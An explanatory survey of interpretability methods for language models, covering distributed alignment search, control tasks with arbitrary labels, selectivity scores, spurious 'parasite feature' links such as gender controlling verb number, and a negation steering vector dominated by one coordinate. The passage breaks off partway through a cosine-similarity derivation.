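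The general version swaps a subspace of several dimensions. It rotates the activation so that the subspace lies along some of the coordinate axes, swaps those coordinates, and rotates back. Geiger and colleagues score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches that of a hypothesised algorithm after the corresponding swap. In one of their tasks, a small network receives four objects and must output "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. In a network that had learned this task, DAS located the two intermediate comparisons with up to 100 per cent accuracy, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 60 per cent.

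### What access to the output adds

DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log P\left(y_s \mid b;\ \text{component along } a \text{ taken from } s\right)$$

where $y_s$ is the word that fits the source input. The model's own output therefore guides the search. A difference in means uses only the activations and the class of each input. So does a probe, which is a classifier trained to read a property from activations, and whose weight vector can serve as the direction $a$.

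A first-order approximation shows how much freedom the output provides. Write $\delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference between the two activations. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the logit of the wanted word minus the logit of the original word. The swap adds $(a^\top\delta)\,a$ to the activation, so the gap between the two logits changes by about

$$(a^\top \delta)\,(a^\top g)$$

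The first factor measures how well $a$ separates the two inputs, and the second how strongly movement along $a$ affects the output. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g$, a direction parallel to $\delta$, like the difference in means, gives a change of $|\delta||g|\cos\varphi$. When the later layers make no use of the difference between the inputs, $\delta$ and $g$ are at right angles and the change is zero. But DAS can choose a direction between the two. The best choice bisects the angle and gives

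$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\delta||g|\,(1+\cos\varphi)$$

When $\delta$ and $g$ are at right angles, this is still half of $|\delta||g|$, so DAS can produce a large effect from a difference that the network was not using.

The approximation holds for small changes and a single pair of inputs, whereas DAS needs one direction that works for hundreds of pairs. Such a direction is easier to find because pairs that differ in the same grammatical feature tend to have similar $\delta$, and $g$ for the same two output words tends to be similar across inputs. A gradient $g$ also exists for any two words in the vocabulary, so if the experimenter replaces "is" and "are" with two unrelated words, DAS can find a new direction for them. The probe and the difference in means stay the same, because the inputs still fall into the same two classes.

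### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang introduced the arbitrary-label control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). At the time, researchers routinely trained probes on language models and took high accuracy as evidence that the model represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a flexible probe might instead have learned the grammar from its own training data.

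Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and used that label for every occurrence of the word. They drew each category about as often as it occurs in the real data. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can only memorise them word by word.

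"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates current transformers. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 per cent on a control task with random labels, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was much better at memorising random labels, with almost no improvement in tagging. When the task was to identify which other word each word depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones (93.0 against 92.3 per cent). Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

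The control also changed which ELMo layer appeared to represent parts of speech better. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe to memorise.

Critics soon questioned what the control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that a look-up table with no trained parameters solves the control task for every word in the training set, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the model's representations as well as the probe, so subtracting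 it does not isolate the probe's contribution. Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the baseline for probes.

### DAS on random networks

The same worry has applied to DAS from the start. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues also tested it on networks with random weights, which solved the four-object task at the chance rate of 50 per cent. Training the rotation did not raise the intervention's score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide random network contains so many accidental pathways that a search can find some that produce the result the experimenter wants.

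In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to answer yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. Using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, they found a subspace for whether the price exceeded the lower limit. Swapping it gave the predicted answer in up to 90 per cent of cases, although the model answered only 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Interventions based on two less plausible hypotheses about the algorithm reached 70 and 72 per cent.

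As a check, the paper repeats the search on a model with the same architecture but random weights, which almost never answered correctly. Depending on the token, swapping gave the predicted answer in 0 to 69 per cent of cases. A program that always gives the more common answer would score 66 per cent, so the upper figure is less serious for the method than it sounds. In the cases near that level, DAS had found a way to make the random model produce "yes" or "no", but not to control which one. DAS could equally well make the model produce "dog" or "give". The subspace DAS found scored 0 per cent on all of the paper's robustness checks and on a second random model.

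Later papers often cite this result as showing that DAS has substantial effects even in random models and with irrelevant labels. The experiment supports this claim when the effect is making a network output particular words, but it gives much less reason to think that DAS can create a working comparison of prices where none exists.

### CausalGym's control

The best-known use of arbitrary labels on interventions is in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words, like the "author" and "authors" pair above. Arora et al. compared seven ways of choosing the direction $a$, all using the one-dimensional swap. For each task, they chose the directions from 400 examples and tested them on 100 others, in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion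 parameters.

They measured the effect of a swap by its log odds-ratio. With $P$ for the model's normal probabilities and $P'$ for those after the swap, this is

$$\log\left(\frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} \cdot \frac{P'(y_s)}{P'(y_b)}\right)$$

where $y_b$ is the word that fits the base sentence and $y_s$ the word that fits the source. Suppose the model initially gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1, and after the swap "he" has 0.2 and "she" 0.8. The odds were 9 to 1 for "he" and are now 4 to 1 for "she", so the ratio is 36 and its natural logarithm is 3.6. A value of zero means no effect, and a negative value means that the swap pushed the odds the wrong way.

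The control task keeps the two classes of input but replaces the two output words. In the gender agreement task, for example, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". No competent model follows a masculine subject with "dog" and a feminine one with "give", so a method that produces this pattern has created the link itself. For each method, Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real task and called the difference selectivity, a term from Hewitt and Liang.

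The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9b, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Effect (log odds-ratio) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trained on the model's output after the swap | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | Weights of a linear classifier for the two classes | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Average of one class minus average of the other | 2.91 | 2.85 |
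| k-means | Difference between two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | Direction of greatest variance | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Difference in means, corrected for covariance | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | Drawn at random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest raw effect. Its score corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. But it ranks third on selectivity, and this reversal grows with model size. DAS is slightly ahead of the probe on selectivity in the three smallest models, but the probe leads from 160 million parameters upwards, and the difference in means overtakes DAS from 1.4 billion. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from having access to the model's output during training.

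The random-direction control would not have revealed this. Random directions had almost no effect in any of the models, so every method except linear discriminant analysis beat them easily. Only training on arbitrary labels distinguished a method that could link the inputs to any pair of words from methods that could not.

### How to read a selectivity score

The probe's selectivity of 3.79 is higher than its raw effect of 3.42, which looks impossible if selectivity is the effect minus something. It comes from the order of the calculation. Arora and colleagues measured effects at every layer $l$ and at several places $r$ in the sentence. Let $R_{l,r}$ be the average effect on the real task and $C_{l,r}$ the average effect on the control. The two scores are

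$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l} \max_r R_{l,r}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l} \max_r \left(R_{l,r} - C_{l,r}\right)$$

where $|L|$ is the number of layers. If no control effect were negative, selectivity could not exceed the raw effect. Some of the probe's control effects must therefore be below zero. Suppose a layer has two places with real effects of 3.4 and 3.3 and control effects of 0 and −0.4. The raw score for the layer is 3.4, but its selectivity is 3.7, because the maximum moves to the place with the negative control.

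The sign of a probe's control effect depends on how the arbitrary labels were assigned. If "dog" stood for the feminine class and "give" for the masculine, the probe's direction would be the same and every control effect would change sign. Taking the maximum afterwards favours places where the sign happened to raise the score. Even random directions benefit, with their score in the smallest model rising from 0.03 to 0.08. DAS benefits less because it trains afresh on the control words and can get a positive control effect with either assignment. The probe had another small advantage in most models, since Arora and colleagues report the better of two versions of it. Neither advantage explains the reversal, because without any bonus from the control the probe would still have a score of up to 3.42, its raw value, well above 2.48.

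DAS may have found something real even when selectivity is low. Selectivity is the difference between the scores of two directions from separate training runs. A large effect on "dog" and "give" proves that DAS could have reached a high score through an artificial link. But when the labels are "he" and "she", the network already contains a genuine link between the subject's gender and the pronoun, and DAS may well have used it. The difference would measure the genuine link's contribution only if artificial links contributed equally in both runs, which is not guaranteed.

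In the control task, only the connection between the classes and the output is arbitrary. The two classes are still masculine and feminine subjects, so DAS cannot succeed unless the activations distinguish them.

Other results in CausalGym are mixed. In two detailed case studies on Pythia-1b, DAS and the probe largely agreed on which words in the sentence mattered at each layer, which would be unlikely if DAS had only exploited accidental patterns in the model. Yet DAS also found an effect at every stage of training, including before the first step, when the model could not have learned any grammar.

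### Aligning any network with any algorithm

CausalGym's control worked for a method that could choose only one direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without such limits. DAS rotates the activation before swapping coordinates, and they replaced this rotation with an arbitrary invertible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map. The experimenter computes $\varphi(h_b)$ and $\varphi(h_s)$, copies some coordinates of $\varphi(h_s)$ into $\varphi(h_b)$, and applies $\varphi^{-1}$ to the result to return to an ordinary activation.

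They proved that with no restriction on $\varphi$, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to host the algorithm's variables.
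5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, assuming exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can act as a look-up table. For each combination of base and source, it sends the swapped vector to some activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, even if the network computes none of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not show that training on a limited number of examples would find such a map.

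Their experiments show that training often finds a good map. They returned to the four-object task and used a small reversible neural network as the map. With the most complex map, the best of five runs scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights and a hidden layer of 16 units. Geiger and colleagues had trained a rotation on the same task and found no improvement over chance in small random networks, so the extra accuracy must come mainly from the more flexible map.

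They then used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order of the names. A non-linear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of all tested sizes (31 to 410 million parameters). The theorem does not cover these results, because its fifth condition excludes networks that cannot do the task. The largest model learned to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every step. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance.

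### Restricting the map and testing generalization

One reply is that a claim about what a network computes assumes a restricted class of maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and his coauthors hold that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. If only rotations are permitted, the claim has content, because the network and the algorithm can fail to align. They add that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do.

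Restricting the intervention to linear maps is hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the experiment with names because the scores follow the model's real ability, but they admit that they cannot formalize this intuition. Allowing only linear maps also makes an assumption about how networks store information, and it does not remove the problem. CausalGym's artificial links needed only one direction, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which reuses CausalGym's odds measure, shows that linear maps can join two unrelated features of a model into a spurious one.

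The other reply is to test whether the learned map works on new data. How much this shows depends on how the new data differs from the training data. CausalGym tested every direction on unseen examples from the same templates, and DAS still controlled "dog" and "give". New names are a harder test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map had low accuracy, so its earlier perfect score had depended on names from the training data.

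Because DAS is trained to produce particular output words, it can learn a subspace that only pushes the model towards those words. Changing the words tests for this. In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied the subspaces learned with "yes" and "no" to instructions that asked for "True" and "False". The score was 83 per cent, close to the model's own accuracy of 84 per cent. A subspace that only pushed the model towards "yes" would be unlikely to transfer so well. In a separate test, a subspace learned with one price range scored 95 per cent on another. These tests, together with the random model's result falling to zero, support the finding in Alpaca better than its original score of 90 per cent does.

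Later benchmarks have adopted the test on new data more readily than the test with arbitrary labels. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating an algorithm's variables inside language models, and DAS performed best overall. For the task with names, its private test set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Its main comparison does not subtract a score for arbitrary labels, so it does not show how much of DAS's lead comes from its access to the model's output.

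## An intervention that makes grammatical gender control verb number

CausalGym's control replaced a model's normal output words with arbitrary ones. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter and colleagues instead linked two things that a language model does represent, by training interventions that made the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the models do not follow one without the intervention.

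### A neuron with no outgoing connections

A competent model chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject, so some direction in its activations must affect the verb's number. Suppose someone adds a neuron to one layer of this model. Its value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model gives exactly the same output as the original on every input.

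An experimenter who used DAS to test whether gender controls verb number in this model could still get a positive result. One direction lies at 45 degrees to both the new neuron's axis and the number direction. If the experimenter takes the component along that direction from "The woman next to the counter" and puts it into "The man next to the counter", the difference in the inert neuron's value shifts the activations along the number direction. The verb can then change from "is" to "are", although the neuron has no effect on the model's normal output.

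Real models have no such neuron, but they have directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the output being tested. Gender, for example, matters for choosing between "he" and "she" but not between "is" and "are".

### Two directions and a theorem

Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates two classes of input. Every activation from one class has a component along the direction above some threshold, and every activation from the other class has a component below the negative of that threshold. They define a steering direction by its effect on the output. The model shows one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb, when the component along the direction is above a threshold, and the opposite behaviour when it is below the negative of that threshold.

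A parasite feature arises when an intervention uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, although the two directions operate independently in the model. Independence is hard to define for a neural network, but the paper gives two conditions as sufficient in general: the two properties are unrelated in the training data, and moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary between outputs along the steering direction.

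The main theorem says that an invertible linear map can create such a link under three assumptions:

1. A steering direction exists for the output, with threshold $t$.
2. A discriminative direction exists for the input property, with threshold $k$.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are compact enough that $\dfrac{g}{s} > \dfrac{m+t}{2k}$.

Here $s$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction, $m$ is the largest component of any activation along the steering direction, and $g$ is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold.

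The proof uses a freedom that rotations lack. Ordinary DAS uses one vector both to measure the difference between two inputs and to change the activation. With a general linear map, these can be two vectors, $r$ and $w$:

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \left(r^\top h_s - r^\top h_b\right) w$$

The only restriction is that $r^\top w = 1$. The proof sets $r$ to the discriminative direction and tilts $w$ towards the steering direction. The tilt must be large enough that swapping between classes changes the output, but small enough that swapping within a class does not.

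A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender, with masculine subjects between −2.4 and −2 and feminine subjects between 2 and 2.4. The second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural above 1 and singular below −1. All the subjects are singular, with a second coordinate of −1.5. Then $k = 2$, $s = 0.4$, $t = 1$, $m = 1.5$ and $g = 0.5$, and the third assumption holds because 1.25 is greater than 0.625.

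Take $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. For a masculine base at (−2.2, −1.5) and a feminine source at (2.2, −1.5), the difference along $r$ is 4.4. The intervention adds 4.4 to both coordinates of the base, giving (2.2, 2.9), so the verb becomes plural. Two subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.4 along $r$, so the intervention can raise the second coordinate only to −1.1, and the verb stays singular.

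A rotation does worse here because its best choice, the direction halfway between the two axes, transfers only half of the gender difference to the second coordinate. The result is (0, 0.7), short of the plural threshold. A second theorem in the paper gives stricter conditions under which rotations also succeed. In this example, a rotation would succeed if the two genders lay more than 2.5 from the centre instead of 2.

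### Gender and verb number in real models

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement well. They matched masculine subjects with singular verbs and feminine subjects with plural verbs, and used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. In some training pairs, both subjects had the same gender, and the intervention was meant to leave the odds unchanged. It acted on the residual stream at the last token of the subject.

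They compared rotations with a slightly richer class of maps. Each richer map rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swaps one of those two coordinates. It can therefore stretch one plane but is otherwise a rotation. Training took about two minutes per layer on a single GPU.

The richer maps gave gender strong control over verb number in many layers, with the largest effect at layer 4. Rotations had some effect but did not link the two properties consistently. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best log odds-ratio was 2.83 for the richer maps, which changes the odds by a factor of about 17, and 2.03 for rotations, a factor of about 8. In GPT-2 medium, rotations scored slightly higher (2.53 against 2.46). The richer class includes every rotation, so its lower score there must come from training or overfitting. The rotation score also shows that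 ordinary one-dimensional DAS can produce this false link, changing the odds by a factor of about 13.

The same method can also make an irrelevant topic control sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", and the intervention used only whether the noun belonged to entertainment or food. Using the intervention to swap the topic made the target word, "positive" or "negative", about 37 times more probable relative to the other on average. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that did not occur in training. In the earlier experiments with non-linear maps, new names revealed that an intervention had only memorised its training data, but new words do not reveal a parasite feature, because both of its directions are general properties of the model.

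### The carry digit in addition

The false link between gender and verb number is harmless because nobody would seriously propose it. The second main experiment in *Parasite Features* tests a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues included this procedure in their benchmark, MIB, as an algorithm that a language model might use. If it does, copying the carry from "18 and 11", where it is 0, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81.

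Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but searches using rotations had failed to find the carry in it. A plausible explanation was that the search needed a more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues trained theirs on 34,400 pairs of problems, intervening at the last token. The intervention controlled the tens digit on 1,000 test problems and worked best at layer 20.

They then kept the same layer and setup, and changed only how much the carry was supposed to change the answer. For example, with a target of 7 instead of 10, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 84. The intervention reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the direction to carry.

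They also removed the discovered plane from the activations at layer 20 and let the model finish. If the last digits of the two numbers are random, 45 of the 100 possible combinations need a carry, so a model that had lost the information about whether to carry would get many sums wrong. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the untouched model and 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent when they removed random planes, so the model barely depends on the plane even though the plane can control the answer.

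The drop of 0.3 points is larger than the typical variation among the ten random planes, so the plane may contribute a little. A small drop also doesn't prove that a component is unused, because other parts of the network can compensate for its removal. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as strong evidence, not proof, adding that the model might still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly. The same test was impossible for gender and verb number, because the model does not perform that task.

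### Mapping the plane

A plot of the discovered plane distinguishes these cases from true number agreement. For each plotted point, Sutter and colleagues picked a random test prompt, moved its activation to that point, and recorded how the output changed. For verbs, they measured how much more likely plural forms became relative to singular ones. For sums, they subtracted the old answer from the new one.

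In both suspicious cases, the original prompts all lay in a region where the output did not change. The two classes of prompt were separated along one diagonal of the plot, but the output changed along the other. A prompt's position on the first diagonal therefore did not predict the model's output, and the intervention had to push the activation along the second diagonal, away from the original prompts, to have an effect.

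They then trained the same kind of map on true number agreement in Pythia-1b, where it reached a log odds-ratio of 4.3 at layer 2. This time, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced verbs of the matching number. A single direction could both separate the prompts and change the output.

The perpendicular pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of the plotting, because the method gave a different pattern for a feature that the model does use. But the comparison covers only one genuine feature, and the two directions of a parasite feature need not be perpendicular. If they were close together, the plot would be harder to interpret.

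### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem with DAS. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions. The "disconnected" direction varies between inputs but cannot affect the output. The "dormant" direction could affect the output but hardly varies between inputs.

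Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third normally carries the input's value to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches the source's value, even though the intervention left the third unit unchanged.

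Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, GPT-2 small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The block computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect the output. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names inside this block, and another in the residual stream after it. They then measured how much swapping along each direction reduced the gap between the logits of the two names. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model gives the wrong name the higher logit on average.

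| Place of the swap | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three results were similar. (No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so they removed the part that three important attention components do not use.)

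Makelov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the block instead contains two real signals that normally cancel out, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They recommended running DAS in the residual stream and checking its results by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that natural activations vary partly along directions that the next layer does not use. A direction that faithfully describes how a model represents something will therefore often have a disconnected part. They regard such cases as facts about distributed representations that a good method should discover.

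They illustrated this with the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. Removing its disconnected part changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the shortened vector to length 1, which weakens the example. In this network, rescaling brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to increase the shortfall. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The copying network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

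Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large relative reduction in the logit gap can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one prediction, so a component that closes half the gap matters even if it cannot change the prediction alone.

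*Parasite Features* addresses this dispute with clearer cases. Makelov and colleagues studied a property that GPT-2 does use, the order of the names, and argued that DAS had found it in the wrong place. In that case, whether a direction counts as faithful depends on what one expects of an explanation. The link from gender to verb number is false by any standard, because the model normally writes "is" after "the woman". Wu and colleagues may be right that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, but that gives no reason to believe in this link.

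The earlier safeguards also fail on the new examples. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, because a model uses gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs. Removing disconnected parts therefore need not weaken the intervention. All the parasite features occurred in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised experimenters to work. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

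### Activations outside their usual range

Another possible safeguard is to check whether an intervention produces activations that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that such activations are common. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference in means, DAS, and replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary). They measured how far the modified activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

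Even a simple swap can have this effect. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre.

Leaving the natural range is often harmless, for example when the change lies along directions that later layers do not use, but it is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding the difference in means turns every example of class B into class A, as intended. For one of the two kinds of B input, the entire effect comes from a hidden unit that is inactive for all natural inputs of either class. The intervention therefore relies on a mechanism that the network never uses on its own, even though the experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis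 about the network. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a limited set of tests could miss the problem.

To reduce these divergences, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each modified activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended combination of properties. In the price-comparison task with Alpaca, a small weight on this term brought the activations closer to their natural range without lowering accuracy. In experiments on artificial data, interventions that stayed closer to the natural range also tended to work better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

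A parasite feature can pass this kind of check. In the two-dimensional example above, the masculine singular subject ended up at (2.2, 2.9), roughly where a feminine plural subject such as "the women" might lie. Sutter and colleagues likewise point out that the steering direction may be active in normal use, so the modified activation can land where activations from other inputs naturally lie.

### Training on a pairing the model cannot be using

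A more direct check is to train the same intervention on a false pairing and see how well it does. The experimenter keeps the layer, type of map, amount of data and training procedure the same, but replaces the hypothesis with one that the model's behaviour rules out. It is worth first confirming that the model does not follow the false rule without the intervention, for instance by checking that it predicts singular verbs after singular feminine subjects.

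A false pairing can change either the input property or the output in the hypothesis. The carry experiment kept the input property and changed the output from 10 to other amounts, which tests whether the input property is specially connected to the proposed output. The gender experiment kept the output of ordinary number agreement and changed the input property, which tests whether almost any property that separates the inputs would have worked. An intervention could do well on one of these controls and badly on the other, so it makes sense to run both.

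If the false pairing works about as well as the real one, as it did for the carry, high accuracy is no reason to believe the hypothesis, though it may still be true. The richer maps that linked gender to verb number also found true number agreement, and only the plot of the plane distinguished the two. A low score on the false pairing is more encouraging if training had a fair chance to succeed. In GPT-2 medium, the richer maps scored lower than rotations, which they include, so a single failed training run does not prove that a type of map cannot create a false link.

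## A steering vector dominated by one coordinate

The false link between gender and verb number came from training. A difference in means involves no training, but it can still mislead when one coordinate of the activations is far larger than the others. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues found such a coordinate while studying how language models represent negation. In two Gemma models, it made steering vectors from different languages look almost identical, but it seems to have had little to do with whether the vectors worked.

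### Adding and removing "not"

English negates a verb by putting "not" after an auxiliary, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before it. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a model nevertheless uses one representation of negation for all four languages. They generated pairs of short sentences that differ only in whether they are negated, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they used 150 pairs to compute a difference in means at one layer, read at the negated verb or adjective, another 100 pairs to choose the settings, and 100 more to test them.

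They then asked the model to translate a test sentence and added a multiple of the vector to every token of that sentence. A positive multiple should add a negation to the translation, and a negative multiple should remove it. They counted a flip only if the translation had the intended polarity, was in the right language, did not degenerate into repetition and otherwise kept its content. Human judges agreed with this automatic scoring on 96.5 per cent of 800 outputs from Gemma-3-4B.

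The vectors worked well in six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In Gemma-3-4B, the English vector added a negation to 98 per cent of English sentences and removed it from 88 per cent. Vectors also transferred between languages, with average success rates of 80 to 95 per cent depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B's English vector had success rates of at least 97 per cent for addition and 93 per cent for removal in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to build it.

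Subtracting the vectors did more than make the word "not" less likely. In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 30 of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

### How one coordinate raises the cosine

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the four vectors in each model using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives the average cosine over the six pairs of languages, before and after setting the largest coordinate to zero.

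| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median one | Its share of squared length, by language | Average cosine with it | Average cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 525 times | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,093 times | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,198 times | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 times | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166 times | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
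| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 times | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

In Gemma-3-4B, a single coordinate accounts for the difference between an angle of about 16 degrees and one of about 50. A short calculation shows why. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors for two languages, scaled to length 1, and suppose that each has a share $p$ of its squared length on the same coordinate, with the same sign. That coordinate contributes $\sqrt{p}\cdot\sqrt{p} = p$ to the cosine. The other coordinates of each vector have a combined length of $\sqrt{1-p}$. If the cosine between these two remainders is $c$, they contribute $(1-p)\,c$, so

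$$\cos(u, v) = p + (1-p)\,c$$

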